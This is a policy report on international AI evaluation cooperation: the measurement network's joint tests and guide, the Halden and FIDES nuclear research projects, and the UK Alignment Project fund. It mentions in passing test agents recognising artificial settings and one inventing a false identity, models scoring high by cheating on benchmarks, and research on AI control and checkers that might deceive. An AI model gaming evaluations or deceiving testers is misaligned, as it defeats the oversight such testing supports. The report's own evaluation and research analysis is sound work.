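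One of the settings was temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. When the testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15 on Intercode, Model E tried more than twice as many different actions, but its average score fell by 39%. Model F's score hardly changed, perhaps because other settings already limited the variety of its output. (The report's closing list of findings and UK AISI's summary swap the two models, but the detailed results indicate that Model E's score fell.) In the other strand, South Korea found no significant effect of temperature on Model A's safety, so how much a setting matters may depend on the model and task.

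The testers also limited the number of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, to 2.5 million per attempt. Model E reached this limit in about 81% of its failed attempts on Cybench, but doubling the limit produced almost no extra successes. Model E was mostly stuck, and in 55% of all its attempts it repeated nearly the same reasoning from one step to the next. Model F tended to abandon attempts early instead. Both models stopped benefiting from extra tokens before they reached 1 million. The members warned that stronger models might make better use of a higher limit, in which case a low one would hide what they can do.

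Some of the failures were the testers' fault. The instructions for one puzzle were to open encrypt.txt, but the file was called encrypt.py, and this error ruined four attempts out of ten. A search of the Intercode records found signs of similar technical faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. A more capable model could have worked around most of these faults, but the scores probably still understate what the two models could do.

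### What such small tests can show

With 156 tasks, chance alone gives a pass rate near 50% a margin of error of about ±8 percentage points (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 156) ≈ 0.08). Model A's 57% in English and 51% in French could easily reflect the same underlying rate. Its lead over Model B in English, 57% to 24%, is much too large to be due to chance. Combining the results from all nine languages reduces the margin of error less than nine separate sets of tasks would, because each language uses translations of the same 156 tasks.

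The true uncertainty is larger still, because Singapore ran each task only once for each model and language, the translations varied in quality, and annotators sometimes disagreed about whether a request was harmful. For example, it was unclear whether sending someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name was safe. The agents also sometimes identified the setting as artificial. One invented a false identity and used it to fill in an application for a US social security number, while advising the user to treat "such simulations responsibly". A model that behaves this way in a test may or may not be more careful in real use.

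These exercises are much better at exposing faults in the tests than at assessing the models. A single institute working in English would probably not have found that AI judges do badly in Telugu, or that an agent may look safer in Farsi because it is less competent in that language. The exercises cannot establish that a model is safe, and nobody can use the results to choose between products because the members withheld the models' names.

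### A new name and a first guide

UK AISI replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025, and by June the American institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Network changed its name in December 2025. After a meeting that CAISI hosted in San Diego, the members confirmed the present name and a focus on the science of measurement, and the United Kingdom became Network Coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

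Britain's role is largely to turn discussion into written guidance. In February 2026, the members published a short list of points they agreed on. They met again in Seoul in July, around the time they completed their first full guide. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) introduces the guide, which is for third-party evaluators, people who test AI systems they did not build.

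*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, begins by advising evaluators to decide why they are testing and define exactly what they want to measure before they pick a benchmark. They should then check that the benchmark measures this and is neither so easy nor so hard that every model gets a similar score.

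Much of the rest concerns capability elicitation, which evaluators usually do by trying different prompts and settings. If they use the final test questions for this, they may end up with prompts that suit those questions and little else, and the score will be too high. The members therefore recommend dividing the questions into separate sets: two to five questions for a first look, about 70–80% for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% for the final test, which evaluators should not look at until then. They also recommend running several trials per question, checking AI judges against human judges on a sample, and keeping full records. Evaluators should read some of those records, because a model can get a high score by cheating, for example by looking up the answers online or finding a solution left in the test environment.

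This advice is relevant to how openly countries can share elicitation methods, which the first Singapore Consensus says could be sensitive. General methods, such as how to divide up the questions, help every evaluator and reveal very little. Sharing the details of particular tests is the danger. In a paper for the Seoul meeting, Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible, but would withhold data sets on chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber hazards, and details of ways around a model's safeguards.

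Institutes need comparable methods to combine their results. If one institute had tested Model E on the hacking puzzles at a temperature of 0.55 and another at 1.15, the second would have reported a score 39% lower, and anyone comparing the two reports might have thought the model had changed. The Network insists on the same scoring everywhere but allows prompts and settings to differ when the aim is to find each model's best performance, as long as evaluators record what they changed and why.

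Comparable methods would also let institutes divide up the work. In the cybersecurity strand, increasing attempts per task from five to ten barely reduced the uncertainty, so an institute with money for more runs would probably learn more from new tasks than from repeating another institute's. But the others could use its results only if every institute scored them the same way.

### Who leads and who pays

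The Network appears to have no common budget. CSIS described only separate national budgets in 2024, and the members have not announced a shared fund for testing since. Each institute seems to pay for its own staff and computing. TechRepublic's *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* reports that members and several non-profits announced more than $11 million at the San Francisco meeting for research on the harms of AI-generated content, but this money was for outside researchers, not the Network's own work.

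The arrangement works because the exercises are cheap enough for one or two leaders to carry most of the cost, and it also gives those leaders most of the control. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Singapore and the United Kingdom did so in all three. Kenya labelled answers in the second exercise and wrote tasks in the third, but Singapore ran those tasks and scored them by its own criteria. There is no record of Kenya running a model in any of the exercises, but the same is true of Canada, so national income cannot be the whole explanation. The published reports do not show whether either country wanted a larger role.

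CSIS had recommended giving more say to members who contribute more. Adan and colleagues would rather give every participant direct access to the models and the lead on at least one strand. Their advice seems better for testing across languages. India is not a member, and Kenya had no control over the scoring, so the people best placed to notice the AI judges' mistakes in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili had little power to correct them.

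The American role has changed the most. The United States founded and first chaired the Network and helped to lead the pilot. It seems to have contributed only comments on the cybersecurity analysis in the second exercise, and it does not appear among the participants in the third, although the testers used a version of Cybench that CAISI had built. It has had more influence on the guidance. The Network's guide refers readers to a CAISI draft, NIST AI 800-2, on point after point. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that CAISI takes part to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". (NIST is the US standards agency, of which CAISI is a part.)

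Because that is an American aim, China is unlikely to be invited soon. The Network can still test Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, and it can test in Chinese, as Australia did in the second exercise. But it cannot expect Chinese developers or China's institutes to adopt methods they did not help write.

Some of the closest cooperation between institutes has happened outside the joint exercises. In November 2024 the American and British institutes shared results from testing an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, though they ran "separate but complementary tests", according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). The models named in the Network's first two exercises, by contrast, were already public. Testing before release is more useful for safety because the developer can still fix what the testers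 find, but it requires the company's consent, and a company may hesitate to give ten governments access.

### Whether the Network gave up on safety

The members argue for a narrow technical remit because good measurement is useful whatever a government wants to do with it. A regulator worried about cyberattacks and a ministry keen to adopt AI both need to know what a model can do. The British government has stressed that trust in AI depends on rigorous testing and that people will not adopt what they do not trust. A narrow remit also has a political advantage, since ten governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is, and how far to regulate it, can still agree that evaluators should keep their records. In late 2024, Hersey (2024) was already asking in *First steps for world’s AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* whether doubts about the future of the American institute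 would hold back cooperation. A remit that avoids the word "safety" has probably made it easier for the United States to stay.

The opposite view is that the Network gave up its purpose when it dropped "safety" from its name. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) drew attention to the omission in its headline, but the objection also concerns the Network's work. The founding members intended to do research on risks and to agree on how to interpret tests. The 2026 guide leaves out interpretation altogether, and it excludes tests of safeguards, of how a model is inclined to behave, and of agents. Nearly everything in the third exercise therefore falls outside the guide, which is closest in subject to the 2024 pilot. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists as an open question whether evaluators should have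 a theory of how the thing they measure could lead to harm, which is a surprising question for a body founded to work on safety to leave open.

The objection describes the guide fairly, but it overstates how much the Network had been doing before. The Network's joint exercises were always about methods, and it never had the money or staff for a large programme of safety research. Even a perfect evaluation only finds a problem, and somebody else has to work out how to fix it. The British institute supports that research through a separate grant programme, the Alignment Project.

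The lack of new exercises is a greater concern than the change of name. Adan and colleagues searched for joint exercises published up to October 2026 and found none after July 2025. Singapore AISI's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026* mentions that Singapore and South Korea have since jointly evaluated data leaks by agents, but they are only two of the Network's ten members. The Network plans to cover agents in its next guidance, but its best evidence on them comes from models its members tested in 2025, which struggled with tools that newer models may handle easily.

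## The Halden project, shared nuclear safety experiments

The institutes in the Network each pay for their own part of a joint test. In nuclear energy, governments and competing companies have gone further by paying into one budget for experiments at a shared facility. The longest-running case, the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, began in June 1958 under what became the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), through which mostly wealthy countries cooperate on nuclear power. Its members used a small research reactor inside a mountain in the town of Halden to see how fuel and reactor parts hold up under harsh conditions. They also studied how control-room operators make mistakes.

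The NEA's members started two other large projects in 1959, an experimental reactor in Britain and a plant in Belgium for reprocessing used fuel. Both had stopped work by 1976, but the Halden reactor ran for another four decades. The Halden project became the model for more than 30 later joint safety projects, according to the NEA's *Main Benefits from 30 Years of Joint Projects in Nuclear Safety* (2012). The later projects lasted four years on average and typically had about a dozen member countries.

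### Who paid and who chose the experiments

Norway's Institute for Energy Technology (IFE) ran the Halden reactor, and the members committed money for three years at a time. The 2000–2002 programme cost about $40 million and had 25 member organisations from 21 countries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, paid $2.85 million under an OECD formula (Travers, 1999, *NRC Plans to Participate in the OECD Halden Reactor Project During 2000–2002*). This was about 7% of the cost, and the NRC received all the results.

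Norway paid the most, about 35% according to IFE's *The Halden Reactor Project* and about 30% according to World Nuclear News' *Halden Reactor to be decommissioned*. Norway has no nuclear power stations, so the research was mainly useful to other countries, though Norway gained a research institute with clients around the world. Singapore is in a similar position in AI. It has no leading frontier developer but does much of the work in the Network's joint tests. In later NEA projects, the host typically paid about half. It usually already had a facility and wanted help paying to keep it open.

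IFE drafted each three-year programme and discussed it with the members. A technical group with a seat for every member commented on the plans and results. A board then approved the experiments and budget each year. Each of the 14 full members had a vote on the board, while the 11 associates, including General Electric, could attend but not vote. Sheron (2011) told the NRC's commissioners in *NRC Participation in the OECD Halden Reactor Project During 2012–2014* that General Electric's rival Westinghouse was by then also an associate.

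Competitors could take part because IFE separated joint research from private contracts. All members received the results of the joint programme, in about 50 reports a year. A member could also hire IFE to run private experiments, for which it paid the full cost and decided whether anybody else saw the data. The joint programme increasingly concentrated on safety and reliability, while companies used private contracts to develop and improve their products. The Singapore Consensus tries to make much the same distinction with its areas of mutual interest. Halden's members decided which work to share one experiment at a time, which is probably easier than agreeing on it for a whole field.

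Limiting the results to members also reduced free riding. In the earlier example of ten states, a state that stayed out still got a benefit of 3, because everybody could use the technique. If only members can use it, a state gets 2 by joining and nothing by staying out. Halden did not exclude outsiders completely, since regulators used the findings in public guidance, but outsiders did not get the underlying data. Limiting access also means that people who could use safety information may have to wait for it. This would matter a great deal in AI if those people were developing a widely used open-weight model.

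### Fuel that ran hotter than expected

A reactor fuel rod is a metal tube, called the cladding, filled with ceramic pellets, usually uranium dioxide. Burnup is the amount of energy a tonne of fuel has produced. Higher burnup lets power companies replace fuel less often, but they need the regulator's permission to increase it. Before regulators raised the limits, Halden's researchers tested fuel at very high burnup, using instruments on the rods to take measurements while the reactor was running.

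Halden researchers found that fuel conducts heat less well as burnup increases. In a solid, evenly heated pellet, the centre is hotter than the surface by q/(4πk), where q is the heat produced per metre of rod and k is the conductivity. If q is 20,000 watts per metre and k is 3 watts per metre per degree, the difference is about 530°C. If the conductivity then falls by a fifth at the same power, the difference rises to about 660°C.

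The computer programs that engineers used to predict fuel behaviour relied mostly on data from low-burnup fuel and left this effect out. They therefore predicted temperatures that were too low, which made the fuel seem safer than it was. The NRC corrected its own programs, which it uses to check companies' safety calculations. In October 2009 it issued a notice encouraging power companies to update theirs.

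Travers listed the corrections to the NRC's programs among Halden's benefits in December 1999, nearly ten years before the notice appeared. The delay was long even for nuclear power, but the finding was still useful because reactors still used the same kinds of fuel. A finding about one AI model would probably be obsolete long before ten years had passed.

The joint programme also tested methods of predicting human error. Researchers designed four simulated emergencies, two with a burst steam-generator tube and two with a loss of the water supply to the steam generators. They compared the methods' predictions with what operators did in Halden's simulator, and the NRC used the conclusions to help decide which methods to rely on. The AI institutes did something similar when they compared AI judges with human annotators. Such work should stay useful longer than a test of a particular model,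 because an institute can reuse a sound method on the next model.

Regulators gave companies a strong reason to pay for Halden's experiments. A company that wanted to use a new fuel or a higher burnup had to convince the NRC that it was safe, and both needed data. At a 2005 hearing on plutonium-bearing fuel for the Catawba plant, the NRC's staff used hundreds of data points from Halden to argue successfully that the fuel would not behave significantly worse in an accident. Most frontier developers don't need this kind of approval before they release a model. They may still want to know how it fails, but they have less reason to pay for an experiment that could delay the release.

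Another difference is that few countries could afford a test reactor, whereas a single institute can run many AI evaluations on its own. Sharing costs makes more sense for experiments that involve training models, such as tests of filters for dangerous biology. Several governments could jointly fund such an experiment and all use the result.

### The closure

The members depended on a single reactor, which the NRC knew was expensive to maintain. The NRC's contribution rose by roughly 10% for 2012–2014, and its staff discussed with IFE how to limit further increases, for example by recruiting more members. In June 2018 IFE's board closed the reactor permanently because of technical and financial problems.

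Test reactors in France, Japan and Canada closed at around the same time. The NEA's safety committee had been warning since 2001 that important research facilities were at risk, and its members had rescued several smaller ones by setting up joint projects. Halden already had a joint project, but it could not prevent the closure. Member countries could decide every three years whether to keep paying, which made it easy to join but left only Norway with a long-term duty to maintain or replace the reactor.

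The project continued without the reactor, mainly by examining fuel and materials that had already been irradiated in it. NEA News' *NEA joint projects* (2011) gives a budget of about €43 million for 2009–2011, and NEA's *Halden Reactor Project* gives about €3.9 million for 2024–2026. The earlier figure also covers the research on operators, which became a separate project in 2021. The fuel project is due to end in December 2026. IFE has put the old results into a database that NEA member countries can use on request.

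### What IFE hid from its clients

In 2019, while IFE was preparing to transfer the results to a new database, employees reported that colleagues had tampered with past experiments. IFE hired outside investigators, and Norway's nuclear safety regulator, DSA, supervised their work. The investigators examined eight contract projects and found misconduct in five, which IFE had carried out for four foreign clients, according to DSA's *Tilsyn ved Institutt for energiteknikk* (2024).

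In some projects, staff had altered the data. The reactor's instruments produced electrical signals, and IFE's software converted them into temperatures and pressures. Staff added a step that adjusted the signals before the conversion, so that the experiment appeared to meet the client's specifications. Ordinary users of the software could not see this step.

In other projects, staff changed the equipment without telling the client. One experiment was meant to show what happens when water enters a cracked fuel rod, and the client had agreed to valves no more than 50 millimetres from the rods. Valves of that kind had failed in an earlier test, so IFE used ordinary ones about 16 metres away, which made the experiment useless as a simulation of a real crack. IFE apparently kept one set of drawings for the client and another showing what it had built. These details come from IFE's preliminary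 account, which the Norwegian regulator, DSA, passed on to the NRC in an email (Sneve, 2020, *Halden*). DSA later confirmed that IFE had moved a valve and that there were two sets of drawings in at least one case.

DSA concluded that the motive was money. IFE had been in financial difficulty in the early 1990s and relied on income from these clients. Some of its managers at the time took part in the misconduct or knew about it. One altered experiment leaked contaminated water in 1997, releasing 5.7% of the annual limit for radioactive iodine. DSA found no sign that IFE had reported the leak.

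IFE's *Report on the Halden reactor investigation* dates the misconduct to 1995–2003. But DSA found that in a project for the Canadian company AECL, the water flowed in the wrong direction from 1995 until 2016. Three of the four clients said the misconduct had not affected safety, and the fourth had not answered when DSA finished its report in October 2024. According to IFE's *Økokrim dismisses formal complaint*, Norway's economic crime authority declined to investigate mainly because most of the events were probably too old to prosecute.

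The investigators interviewed staff, reviewed documents and checked a sample of joint experiments, and found no sign of tampering. IFE says this established that there were no irregularities in the joint programme. That slightly overstates the evidence, because the joint programme used the same reactor and institute, and a sample could miss a well-hidden change. The investigators thought they found no tampering because all the member countries could see the results. This is plausible, but IFE may also have had less reason to cheat in the joint programme, where a failed experiment was less likely to lose it a contract.

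AI evaluators have a similar problem when they depend on a few developers for their income and can publish only what those developers allow. They might be more tempted to please the client than to deceive it, but either way few other people can check the work. IFE's staff altered the data after the instruments had recorded it, so access to the original signals would have helped an outsider catch them. Singapore gave the other institutes comparable access when it shared its records in the Network's third exercise. But raw records would not have revealed a valve in the wrong place. To detect that, somebody has to inspect the equipment or, in AI, confirm which model and settings the tester used.

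### FIDES, a network of reactors

The NEA's members responded to the closures by spreading the work across several reactors. Their Framework for Irradiation Experiments (FIDES) began in 2021, and a second agreement, FIDES-II, took effect in October 2022. It uses reactors in countries including Belgium, the Czech Republic, Japan and the United States. If one reactor closes, the members lose some experiments but not the whole programme.

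All FIDES-II members pay into a common fund, and those with a special interest in an experiment contribute extra money, equipment or staff time. NEA's *Second Framework for Irradiation Experiments (FIDES‑II)* puts the fees for 2024–2027 at €13 million and the value of the work at about €30 million. The members include the rival fuel suppliers Framatome, Westinghouse and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries.

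Idaho National Laboratory, in the United States, runs a FIDES-II experiment on sudden power surges in high-burnup fuel. Most earlier tests used surges of 5 to 30 milliseconds, while those in a commercial reactor would probably last 30 to 80. Shorter surges put more strain on the cladding, so the earlier results may understate the fuel's strength. Westinghouse supplies used fuel for the experiment, and French and Japanese institutes help plan it.

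The NEA's *Agreement on the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency Framework for Irradiation Experiments II* sets out who makes decisions and who gets the results. Members try to reach consensus. If they fail, most decisions need the support of members that provide two thirds of the money. American organisations pay about 23% of the fees in the current term and French ones about 19%, so together they can block such a decision. Large contributors therefore have more power than they had at Halden, where each country had one vote.

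The group behind an experiment owns its results, and the other members may use them for their own research. Outsiders normally have to wait until October 2031, nine years after the agreement took effect, and even then only NEA member countries can ask for the data. Such a long delay would make little sense for AI safety techniques. An AI version could give members a few months' head start, but that might not be enough to persuade anybody to pay.

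FIDES-II shows that commercial rivals can share safety experiments, but it is weaker evidence that rival powers can. Only organisations from NEA member countries may apply, and any existing member can veto an application. China belongs to what remains of the Halden fuel project but not to FIDES-II. Russian institutes were associates at Halden for years, but Russia's membership is now suspended.

An AI programme would also need a different timetable. In one FIDES-II experiment, samples of new cladding will stay in a Czech power station for up to about 30 months, and researchers expect to examine them until 2032. The members met in April 2026 to choose experiments for a term that starts a year later (NEA, 2026). By the time an AI programme on that schedule began, developers might have replaced the models it was meant to study. Some NEA projects handle uncertainty better by leaving the last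 one or two tests open until the members have seen the first results. An AI programme could similarly leave most of its budget open and commit in advance only to things that stay useful from one model to the next, such as staff, compute and testing software.

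## The Alignment Project, a pooled fund for alignment research

Halden's members put their money into one site because their experiments needed a reactor. Much alignment research needs only people and compute, so a fund can pay researchers wherever they already work. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British member of the Network, launched such a fund, the Alignment Project, on 30 July 2025. The fund pays for research on how to build AI systems that do not attempt dangerous actions, and on how to stop them if they do.

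The fund began with just over £15 million. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists the first backers, including Canada's AI safety institute, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), two British public research funders, several philanthropic and venture funds, Anthropic, and the cloud company Amazon Web Services (AWS). In February 2026 OpenAI added £5.6 million, and Microsoft and Australia's AI safety institute joined too. The total was then £27 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

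That is about $36 million, close to the Halden programme's $40 million budget for 2000–2002, though a dollar bought more then. The public money comes from Britain, Canada and Australia, only three of the Network's ten members. The other seven can read whatever the grantees publish, so the backers accept some free riding.

### From application to award

Researchers at universities, non-profits and start-ups, or in small independent teams, could apply from any country if they passed checks on their finances and legal status. The first step was a short expression of interest, due by 10 September 2025. UK AISI's research sponsors, who are experts on its staff, judged whether each idea was relevant, feasible, innovative and likely to lead to something usable, and whether the team could deliver it. Applications had to meet all five criteria.

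Shortlisted applicants then had about four weeks to develop a full plan and budget with a sponsor's help. The sponsor then withdrew, a separate panel assessed the finished proposals, and a selection board made the decisions. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) says the sponsor withdrew to avoid "advocacy bias", which is sensible, because someone who has spent a month improving a proposal will probably want it to win.

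UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The funded projects are in eight countries. About one in eight applications reached the shortlist, and 59% of those received funding, so slightly under 7.5% of all applications succeeded.

The sponsors thus made most of the rejections. The timetable in the AI Security Institute's *How to apply* put the first-stage results just one week after the deadline. If the sponsors kept to it, they had five working days for more than 800 applications. Rejected applicants received no individual feedback. A panel independent of the sponsors could not recover good ideas rejected at this stage, because it never saw them.

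The average award is £450,000 (£27 million divided by 60), within the advertised range of £50,000 to £1 million. The average cash grant may be lower, because the total may include the computing credits, worth up to £5 million, that AWS offered. Subtracting the full £5 million would give an average of about £370,000.

The original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects, a third of the shortlist, at £450,000 each. The later contributions of £12 million raised that share to almost 60%. The additional projects had already been through the same expert review, so the backers did not have to run a new competition.

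### What the grantees receive and study

The fund covers all of a project's eligible costs, including salaries and a share of office costs. It normally pays monthly in arrears, after the grantee has reported on agreed milestones. Waiting a month for money is easy for a university but may be hard for a two-person team.

Grantees can also ask for cloud computing to run large experiments, which academic budgets rarely cover. A sponsor from UK AISI checks progress and can discuss ideas during the project, typically in monthly calls. Companies may receive venture capital instead of a grant, in exchange for a share of the business.

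The grantee owns any resulting intellectual property. The Alignment Project receives a free, worldwide licence to use it and can pass that licence on to others. This arrangement is much more open than the nuclear projects, whose members kept the detailed results to themselves for years. But it does not guarantee publication, because UK AISI told applicants that it would settle any limits on publishing case by case, depending on who was funding the work.

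One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, for a system called Scientist AI. One part of the system proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two parts communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little tendency as possible to pursue its own goals, since a checker with goals might have a reason to deceive. The system also tracks where its web data came from and how trustworthy each source is.

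The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying mechanism design to AI alignment. Mechanism design is the study of how to write rules, such as those of an auction, that give self-interested participants a reason to behave well. One of their subjects is memory. A developer can make an AI system forget, which no employer can do to a worker, and this allows methods of control that economists have had little reason to study. For example, a system that retains nothing between tasks would be less able to carry out a long-term plan.

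At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are studying optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's internal numbers during training. Existing optimisers produce strong models, but researchers cannot easily predict which of many possible solutions training will reach. Silverstein helped develop an optimiser whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. If it works at a larger scale, developers might use it to steer training away from simple but misaligned solutions.

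The Stanford project is also clearly dual-use. The team will test whether a change to the model's design speeds up training and improves performance, and an AI company would welcome both even if they did nothing for safety. UK AISI presumably judged that the gain in predictability was worth the risk of helping to make models more capable. Most research on how training behaves is dual-use to some degree.

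The awards were announced in February 2026 and projects last one year by default, so most of the work is still under way and there is little to judge yet. Each grantee must submit a final report, which UK AISI will compare with what the grantee promised. It will take longer to find out whether any developer uses the techniques.

### One pot or several

The Alignment Project has features of both a common pot and a virtual common pot. In a common pot, funders merge their contributions and spend them on the best proposals from any country. In a virtual common pot, they issue a joint call for proposals, but each funder pays only for projects from its own country or within its remit.

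Canada's part is the clearest example of a virtual common pot. CIFAR committed C$1 million and funded four projects, all at Canadian universities (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). Each project receives C$165,000 (roughly £90,000) for one year, a fifth of the fund's average. The four grants total C$660,000. CIFAR has said a second year is possible, and the remaining C$340,000 would cover that for two of the projects, or pay for compute.

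Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta leads one of the four, on failures too rare for ordinary testing to find. If a model does something dangerous once in a million requests, testers need about three million requests to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)³'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). Jiang plans to estimate such rates with statistical tools for rare events, which evaluators of language models seldom use. Only Canada funded the work, but the result would be useful in any country.

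An invented example illustrates the effect on quality. Suppose countries A and B each pay for three grants. Reviewers score A's proposals 95, 92, 90, 88, 84 and 80, and B's proposals 91, 78 and 72.

| Arrangement | Grants to A | Grants to B | Scores of the funded projects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common pot | 5 | 1 | 95, 92, 91, 90, 88, 84 | 90.0 |
| Virtual common pot | 3 | 3 | 95, 92, 91, 90, 78, 72 | 86.3 |
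| Virtual common pot plus two grants open to both | 5 | 3 | 95, 92, 91, 90, 88, 84, 78, 72 | 86.3 |

The common pot funds better research, but B's taxpayers pay for three grants and only one goes to B's researchers, which B's finance minister may not accept for long. The virtual common pot is fair to the countries that pay, since B gets back what it put in. It is unfair to some applicants, because A's researchers with scores of 88 and 84 lose to B's with 78 and 72. A researcher whose country has contributed nothing fares even worse, because no funder will pay for the project, however good it is.

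The loss of quality may be smaller than it looks, because reviewers disagree and a ten-point gap could partly reflect who happened to read which proposal. If B would otherwise refuse to join, the alternative is A's three grants alone, so the virtual pot adds three projects that would not have existed.

Funding open to applicants from any country fixes most of the problem. In the last row of the table, a donor pays for two more grants open to anyone, and they go to the proposals scoring 88 and 84. The only remaining oddity is that B's 72 is still funded ahead of A's 80. The Alignment Project seems to work somewhat like this. UK AISI accepted applications from everywhere, and OpenAI's contribution went to projects that had already passed review. LawZero is based in Montréal but is not among CIFAR's four projects, so another backer must have paid for it, and Canadian applicants were evidently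 not limited to Canadian funding.

The virtual pot has a political advantage because it lets ministers present their contributions as domestic investment. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the investment in "these Canadian researchers" would build economic resilience at home. He could not easily have said that about money sent to a fund in London. Because some of its money may go abroad, the British government has to make a different argument, and it presents the fund as proof that Britain leads the world in AI safety.

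Even in the shared part of the fund, each backer may score applications by its own criteria and offer its own contract, so a Canadian research institute, a British ministry and a venture fund can take part without agreeing on legal terms. UK AISI's standard contract is not negotiable. Separate criteria and contracts could be awkward for a team with members in several countries, because two backers might want different things from the same piece of work.

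### The second round

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the British government both promised that a second round would open that summer, and AISI's *Our priority research areas* still said so in March. By August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* said instead, without giving a reason, that the institute was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to offer other academic grants.

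One likely cause is that the people who ran the fund left. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he was moving back to California for family reasons and would start a non-profit there. At least two members of the alignment team, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, became co-founders of the non-profit, Resolution, which has its main office in Berkeley and has recruited more researchers from the same team. The grant round is hard to run without its expert sponsors, who read every application and then help a hundred teams rewrite theirs.

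A shortage of money may have been a second cause. In February the government described the £27 million as available for alignment research, but the institute said in its later notice that the first round alone used more than that. The new backers had therefore paid for a bigger first round, and a second would have needed new contributions. The government gave UK AISI another £120 million in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *UK Sets £165 Million AI Biosecurity Plan Ahead of Budget* (2026), but by then the summer had passed, and none of the money seems to be reserved for a new round.

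No similar fund has replaced the Alignment Project so far. UK AISI has run other grant schemes, including a Challenge Fund with awards of up to £200,000 (AI Security Institute, *Grants*). In October 2026, the institute was still recruiting someone to lead alignment work on risks from AI agents.

The people who left received a larger sum. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports $108 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, plus $52 million that depends on hiring and on how much compute Resolution needs. The full amount is more than four times the size of the Alignment Project. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation, while the Alignment Project took almost seven months from its launch to its awards.

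Resolution will spend nearly all of this on its own staff and compute. Its founders argue that researchers with different approaches make faster progress in one building than in separate groups that compare notes twice a year. They may well be right, particularly if superintelligence is only a few years away, as they think it could be. But a mathematician with one good idea in Nairobi or Warsaw could apply to the Alignment Project without moving. Resolution has only a small budget for grants to outsiders, and its founders acknowledge they do not plan to train people early in their careers.

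The fund has proved fragile as a form of international cooperation. It relied on a small team inside one government, and none of the other backers took over when that team broke up. Halden also depended on regular renewals, but it had permanent staff to draft the next programme and ask for the money.

### When AI companies pay

OpenAI's £5.6 million is about 21% of the total. AWS's credits could be worth almost as much, and neither government announcement gives the amounts Anthropic and Microsoft contributed. So companies that build or host frontier models are helping to pay for research into whether such models are safe. Critics of industry-funded science would expect this to influence what researchers study and how prominently they report unfavourable results, even if no company asks for favourable treatment.

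OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* answers part of this objection. The company says that its money does not influence the selection process and only increases the number of vetted projects the fund can support. Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit, helps administer the grant. OpenAI says it wants the research done elsewhere because today's dominant methods may fail and outsiders are more likely to be working on something different.

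The timing supports OpenAI's account. UK AISI had closed applications and fixed its criteria months before it announced the company's contribution, so OpenAI had little opportunity to shape the call. OpenAI's restraint is weaker as a general safeguard, because the rules let every backer score proposals for itself, and another company, or OpenAI in a later round, could choose differently.

Some members of the expert board that guides the fund's research focus have ties to AI companies or grant recipients. Zico Kolter also sits on OpenAI's board, as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* pointed out at the launch. Sydney Levine is at Google DeepMind, and Bengio's non-profit won a grant. In a field this small, a board with no such ties would probably lack expertise. UK AISI promised to consider conflicts of interest from the first stage onwards, and a public record of who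 stepped aside from which decisions would make this promise easier to trust.

How much this matters depends on the research. A theorem about rare failures or a paper on the economics of forgetting does not evaluate any company's product, so OpenAI gains little by discouraging it. The pressure is greater when a project tests a particular company's model, needs that company's permission to examine the model's internals, or might find that the company's main safety method does not work. An unconditional right to publish would be most valuable for these projects, but the fund's rules leave that right to be settled case by case.

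Other schemes give companies a larger role. OpenAI ran the competition for its earlier $10 million programme, *Superalignment Fast Grants*, itself, with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt as its partner. The AI Safety Fund falls somewhere between that programme and the Alignment Project. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced the fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million from those companies and from philanthropists. The forum appointed an outside non-profit, the Meridian Institute, to administer the grants. The fund's first priority was better ways of testing frontier models, so its grantees come closer to inspecting the donors' own products than most of the Alignment Project's theorists do.

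A 2026 call for research on multi-agent safety, or what can go wrong when many AI agents interact, offers up to $10 million. A single topic makes proposals easier to compare, but the funders have to decide in advance which problem matters. The Alignment Project left more of that decision to applicants. One of its Canadian grantees, Zhijing Jin of the University of Toronto, is using game theory to study much the same problem as the 2026 call.

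Refusing company money would mean losing OpenAI's share, which pays for about 12 of the 60 projects at the average grant. There is also a good argument that the firms creating a risk, rather than taxpayers, should pay to reduce it. A compulsory levy would make companies pay without letting them threaten to withdraw the money. So far, governments have secured only voluntary gifts.

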